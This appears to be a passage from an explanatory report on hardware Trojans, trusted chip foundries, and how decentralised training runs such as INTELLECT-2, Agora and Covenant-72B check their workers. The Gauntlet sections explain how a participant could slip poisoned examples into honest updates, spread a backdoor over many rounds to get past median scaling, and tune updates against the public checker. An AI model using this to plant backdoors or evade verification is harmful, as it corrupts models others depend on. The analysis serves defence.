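Such a scheme still has several unsolved problems. The owner has the chips for years and could try to change what they record, with far more money than the researchers behind TEE.fail had. Neither side would readily trust a monitoring chip that the other had designed or manufactured. Some proposals therefore rely on simple devices that both sides can take apart, or on a small jointly controlled cluster that recomputes samples of the work. That cluster would need access to real weights and data without leaking anything,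 and would have to reproduce results from many types of chip.

Inspectors would also have to find all the chips. A register of data-centre processors would leave out consumer graphics cards. A declared run could also still train a dangerous model if the agreement limited only the run's size.

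## Practice outside the laboratory

Researchers built nearly all the Trojans and backdoors described so far. Outside the laboratory, chip buyers and organisers of shared training runs have often protected themselves by choosing whom to work with. Few attacks have been confirmed, so it is hard to judge how well their precautions work.

### Trusted foundries

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that advanced chip production was moving to countries whose interests might one day conflict with US interests. The board believed that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find an altered chip, and that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication". A buyer who accepts this view has to control how the chips are made.

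The armed forces had little influence over manufacturers, because they bought only 1 to 2% of the world's chips, compared with 7% in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA) had its own factory for classified chips, but it had become obsolete and was too expensive to keep up to date. According to the National Academies, the Department of Defense and the NSA therefore contracted with IBM in 2004 for access to a trusted foundry. A defence agency accredited other suppliers, and in 2012 the department required critical custom chips to come from trusted suppliers.

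Under the IBM contract, some foundry staff needed security clearances, and the foundry had to account for the parts throughout production. These controls limited who could alter a chip but did not involve testing the finished product. The government paid for a fixed amount of production each year and lost whatever it didn't use.

The programme also depended on IBM, which was the department's only source of leading-edge chips for more than a decade, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. In 2015, IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which is based in the United States but foreign-owned. Two years later, the Defense Science Board (2017) concluded that the department could not afford its own foundry and recommended using commercial foundries under a strategy that did not rely on trust alone. However, the department still pays for trusted access. Munoz (2023)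 reports a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth $3.1 billion.

### A secret key in a military-grade chip

The best-documented discovery of a hidden function in a commercial chip concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA for military and industrial use. Its designer, Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, advertised that nobody could read a customer's circuit design back out of the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012, *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*) sent many combinations of commands to the chip's test port and measured the power use for each to distinguish commands with different functions. They found an undocumented function that reads out the customer's design if the user supplies a secret key, and they extracted the key with a more sensitive measuring technique. The function is part of the silicon, so a software update can't remove it.

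An early draft reached the internet by accident, and blogs reported that Chinese manufacturers had put a backdoor in American chips. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever claiming this. But the same web page includes a letter he sent to governments the year before, which described the chip as made in China and the backdoor as "inserted by the manufacturer", so the misunderstanding is easy to explain. According to the conference paper, an outsider can't tell who added such a feature, or at what stage.

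Microsemi denied that the chips had a deliberate backdoor. In a statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said that an internal facility for factory tests was disabled in every chip it shipped and could be opened only with the customer's own passcode. According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi later confirmed that the function he had found was the factory test interface. Both sides accept that the interface exists but disagree about whether it bypasses the customer's protection. Both had a commercial interest, since Microsemi sold the chips and Woods's company offered the scanning technology.

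Skorobogatov and Woods call an undocumented function a backdoor if it gives supposedly impossible access to a customer's design. A test interface could meet this definition even if its designers meant no harm. A hardware Trojan, however, must be malicious, and nobody has shown malice here. If Actel's own engineers designed the interface, even a perfect comparison between the chip and its layout would have shown no difference.

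### The disputed server boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had attached spy chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made by Supermicro, a Californian company, and used them to infiltrate Apple and Amazon, among others. Such an attack would add a separate chip to a circuit board rather than alter an existing chip.

The companies denied the report, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms' China hack denials* (2018). That December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its boards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware.

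Bloomberg published a second article in February 2021, which described the events in the first as part of a longer chain. Supermicro (2021) rejected this too, and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident had ever occurred. Bloomberg has not withdrawn the story. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, accepts that some kind of espionage may have happened, but notes that a named source had disavowed the first article and that the second relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand accounts. According to Prucková, in *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, some US agencies kept buying Supermicro's products, reportedly for unclassified purposes.

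Supermicro's tests are inconclusive because a sample could miss boards altered for only a few customers. The lack of a physical specimen is better evidence against the story. Anyone who found an extra chip on a board could photograph it, X-ray it and show it to other experts, which is far easier than exposing a few altered transistors among billions. Hackett asked why no such chip had appeared in public in more than two years.

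### What the lack of confirmed cases shows

No Trojan inserted by a foundry appears to have been publicly confirmed. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* mentions only unconfirmed reports of compromised hardware. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2017 that it had observed what "may have been unsuccessful attacks" on critical weapons systems through malicious insertion, but couldn't tell whether such activity was widespread. The confirmed commercial examples it listed were of a different kind: Volkswagen fitted its own cars with a device to cheat emissions tests, somebody put hidden code into Juniper's network routers, and the chip company FTDI used a driver update to disable computers that contained clones of its chips.

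The lack of cases would be more reassuring if people inspected more chips. Suppose an inspector took apart 1,000 randomly chosen chips of one design and found no alterations. The inspector could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of chips of that design were altered. A production run of a million could still contain almost 3,000 altered chips, and the inspector would learn nothing about other designs. A foundry might also alter only part of a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a foundry targeting some of the smart cards that customers use to log in to a bank.

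A Trojan may also go unrecognised after it has done damage, because the effect can look like a design flaw. Accidental flaws can escape notice for years. The Defense Science Board cites Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips produced from 2010 onwards that lets a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. It affected essentially every computer made in that period, but researchers didn't publish the attack until 2015. A Trojan in a few hundred chips, with a trigger known only to the attacker, could stay hidden much longer.

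The record makes it unlikely that foundries often sell mass-market chips with Trojans that act frequently, because many customers would see the same failures. Attackers may also have little need for Trojans. Complex chips inevitably contain accidental weaknesses, and an attacker who finds a useful one avoids the expense and risk of inserting a Trojan. The board reported that exercises by all three US military services had shown that exploiting such weaknesses works.

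### Who could join the large shared training runs

Organisers of internet-based training runs began with a similar policy, admitting only contributors they had approved. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, did this in 2024 for INTELLECT-1, which used up to 14 groups of machines. Nous Research did the same in 2025 for Consilience, trained on its Psyche network. Psyche also picks some participants at random as witnesses, who confirm that the others' results have arrived. This identifies participants who have dropped out, but it doesn't show that the results are harmless.

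| Run | Organiser | Weights in the model | Who could join | Main check on workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Approved contributors | Approval in advance |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Approved contributors | Approval in advance, and witnesses who confirm that results arrive |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Anyone, but only to generate text | Comparison of the text with fingerprints of the model's activations |
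| Agora | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | Anyone could apply | Verification of the software before admission |
| *Covenant-72B* | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Anyone with enough hardware | The effect of each update on the loss |

In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 reinforcement learning run by Prime Intellect, outside volunteers' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, while the company's own machines updated the weights. Each volunteer also sent a short fingerprint of the model's activations, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier could process a finished answer in a single pass through the model and compare the activations with the fingerprint, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token. This check exposes volunteers who save money by running a smaller model. A correct fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model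 generated it, so Prime Intellect also tested whether the model was likely to have chosen those tokens.

Agora's gatekeeper program stops people from joining with modified software, but the owner of an admitted machine might still find a way to change what it sends. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, developed Sentinel to detect such false values. Their published tests used simulated attackers and don't show how often real volunteers cheat.

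### How Covenant-72B scored its workers

The Covenant run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. As *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes, workers can be anywhere in the world and remain anonymous. The entry requirement was still high, since each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run.

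A program called Gauntlet decided whose work to use. In each round, a worker trained for 30 steps on data assigned to it and uploaded a compressed update. A validator, the network's name for a verifier, applied the update to a copy of the model and measured the improvement

s(D) = L(θ; D) − L(θ′; D),

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update, and L is the loss on a small batch of text D. The validator did this for some of the workers each round and kept a running ranking, so one unlucky batch didn't decide a worker's position. It also ran quicker checks on everyone, such as whether a worker was still online and had the current version of the model.

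Gauntlet computes s separately for text from the worker's assigned data and for other text. A worker who trained as instructed should improve the model slightly more on the assigned data, for example by 0.020 compared with 0.015 on the other text. If the improvement is larger on the other text, the worker receives a negative score. An update copied from another worker has no particular advantage on the copier's assigned data, so the copier will often fail this comparison and fall in the ranking over time.

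These checks probably take little computation. Each worker processed 30 × 192 = 5,760 pieces of text per round, and training on a piece takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. If the validator ran the model on 50 pieces before and after applying an update, it would use about 0.6% as much computation as the worker.

On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9. The difference doesn't measure cheating, because the organisers accepted at most 20 updates and kept a few more workers active to replace any who left. *Covenant-72B* attributes rejections to failed checks or low quality, and mentions suspected copying as one example, but doesn't say how many there were of each. None of the five projects appears to have publicly reported a backdoor or an attempt to plant one.

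Gauntlet is well suited to catching workers who want payment for little or no work, because a useless update doesn't reduce the loss. But an update that plants a backdoor can pass the same test. An attacker could train honestly on most of the assigned text and add a few poisoned examples, and the update would still reduce the loss on ordinary text.

The organisers also scaled updates relative to their median size, so that no worker could dominate the average with a very large one. This slows an attacker down but doesn't necessarily stop them. If 17 workers contribute equally, an attacker who wants to change the model by Δ has to contribute 17Δ in total, which could be a tenth of Δ in each of 170 rounds. Honest updates might undo part of the change. Compression may also make the attack harder, because workers send only 64 of every 4,096 values, but each worker's machine selects those values.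 Nobody has reported testing a backdoor against Gauntlet.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose an attack is worth V to the attacker if it goes unnoticed, the attacker loses D if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. The attack then pays on average if

(1 − p)V > pD.

A deposit of $100,000 removes the expected profit from a backdoor worth $100,000 if the organiser catches half of all attackers. If the organiser catches only 1%, the deposit would have to be $9.9 million.

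A foundry has far more to lose than a volunteer. Even a 1% chance of being caught and losing a contract the size of the Pentagon's with GlobalFoundries would mean an expected loss of $31 million, not counting other customers who might leave. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* argues that companies hoping to stay in business are unlikely to sabotage their own products, and that a disgruntled employee or someone planted by a spy agency is a more likely culprit. The company's potential losses don't deter such a person in the same way. A government could also pressure a foundry or compensate it for the risk.

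An anonymous worker who attacks a training run on Bittensor risks losing future payments and having to pay to join again. The hardware is also expensive, since renting eight processors at $4 an hour each costs about $770 a day. But the attacker's updates also contain useful work, so the network's payments for them might cover much of the cost of the attack. Anyone who later discovered a backdoor might be able to trace it to an account using stored copies of the updates. That wouldn't necessarily identify a person, because accounts on Bittensor can change owners.

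Openness also gives attackers information. In 2005 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to keep its detection abilities secret, since an adversary who knew them could design an attack to avoid them. Gauntlet's method is public, so an attacker can test updates against a private copy until one passes. INTELLECT-2's organiser reduced the danger by keeping the weight updates on its own machines and giving strangers only work that it could check with little computation.
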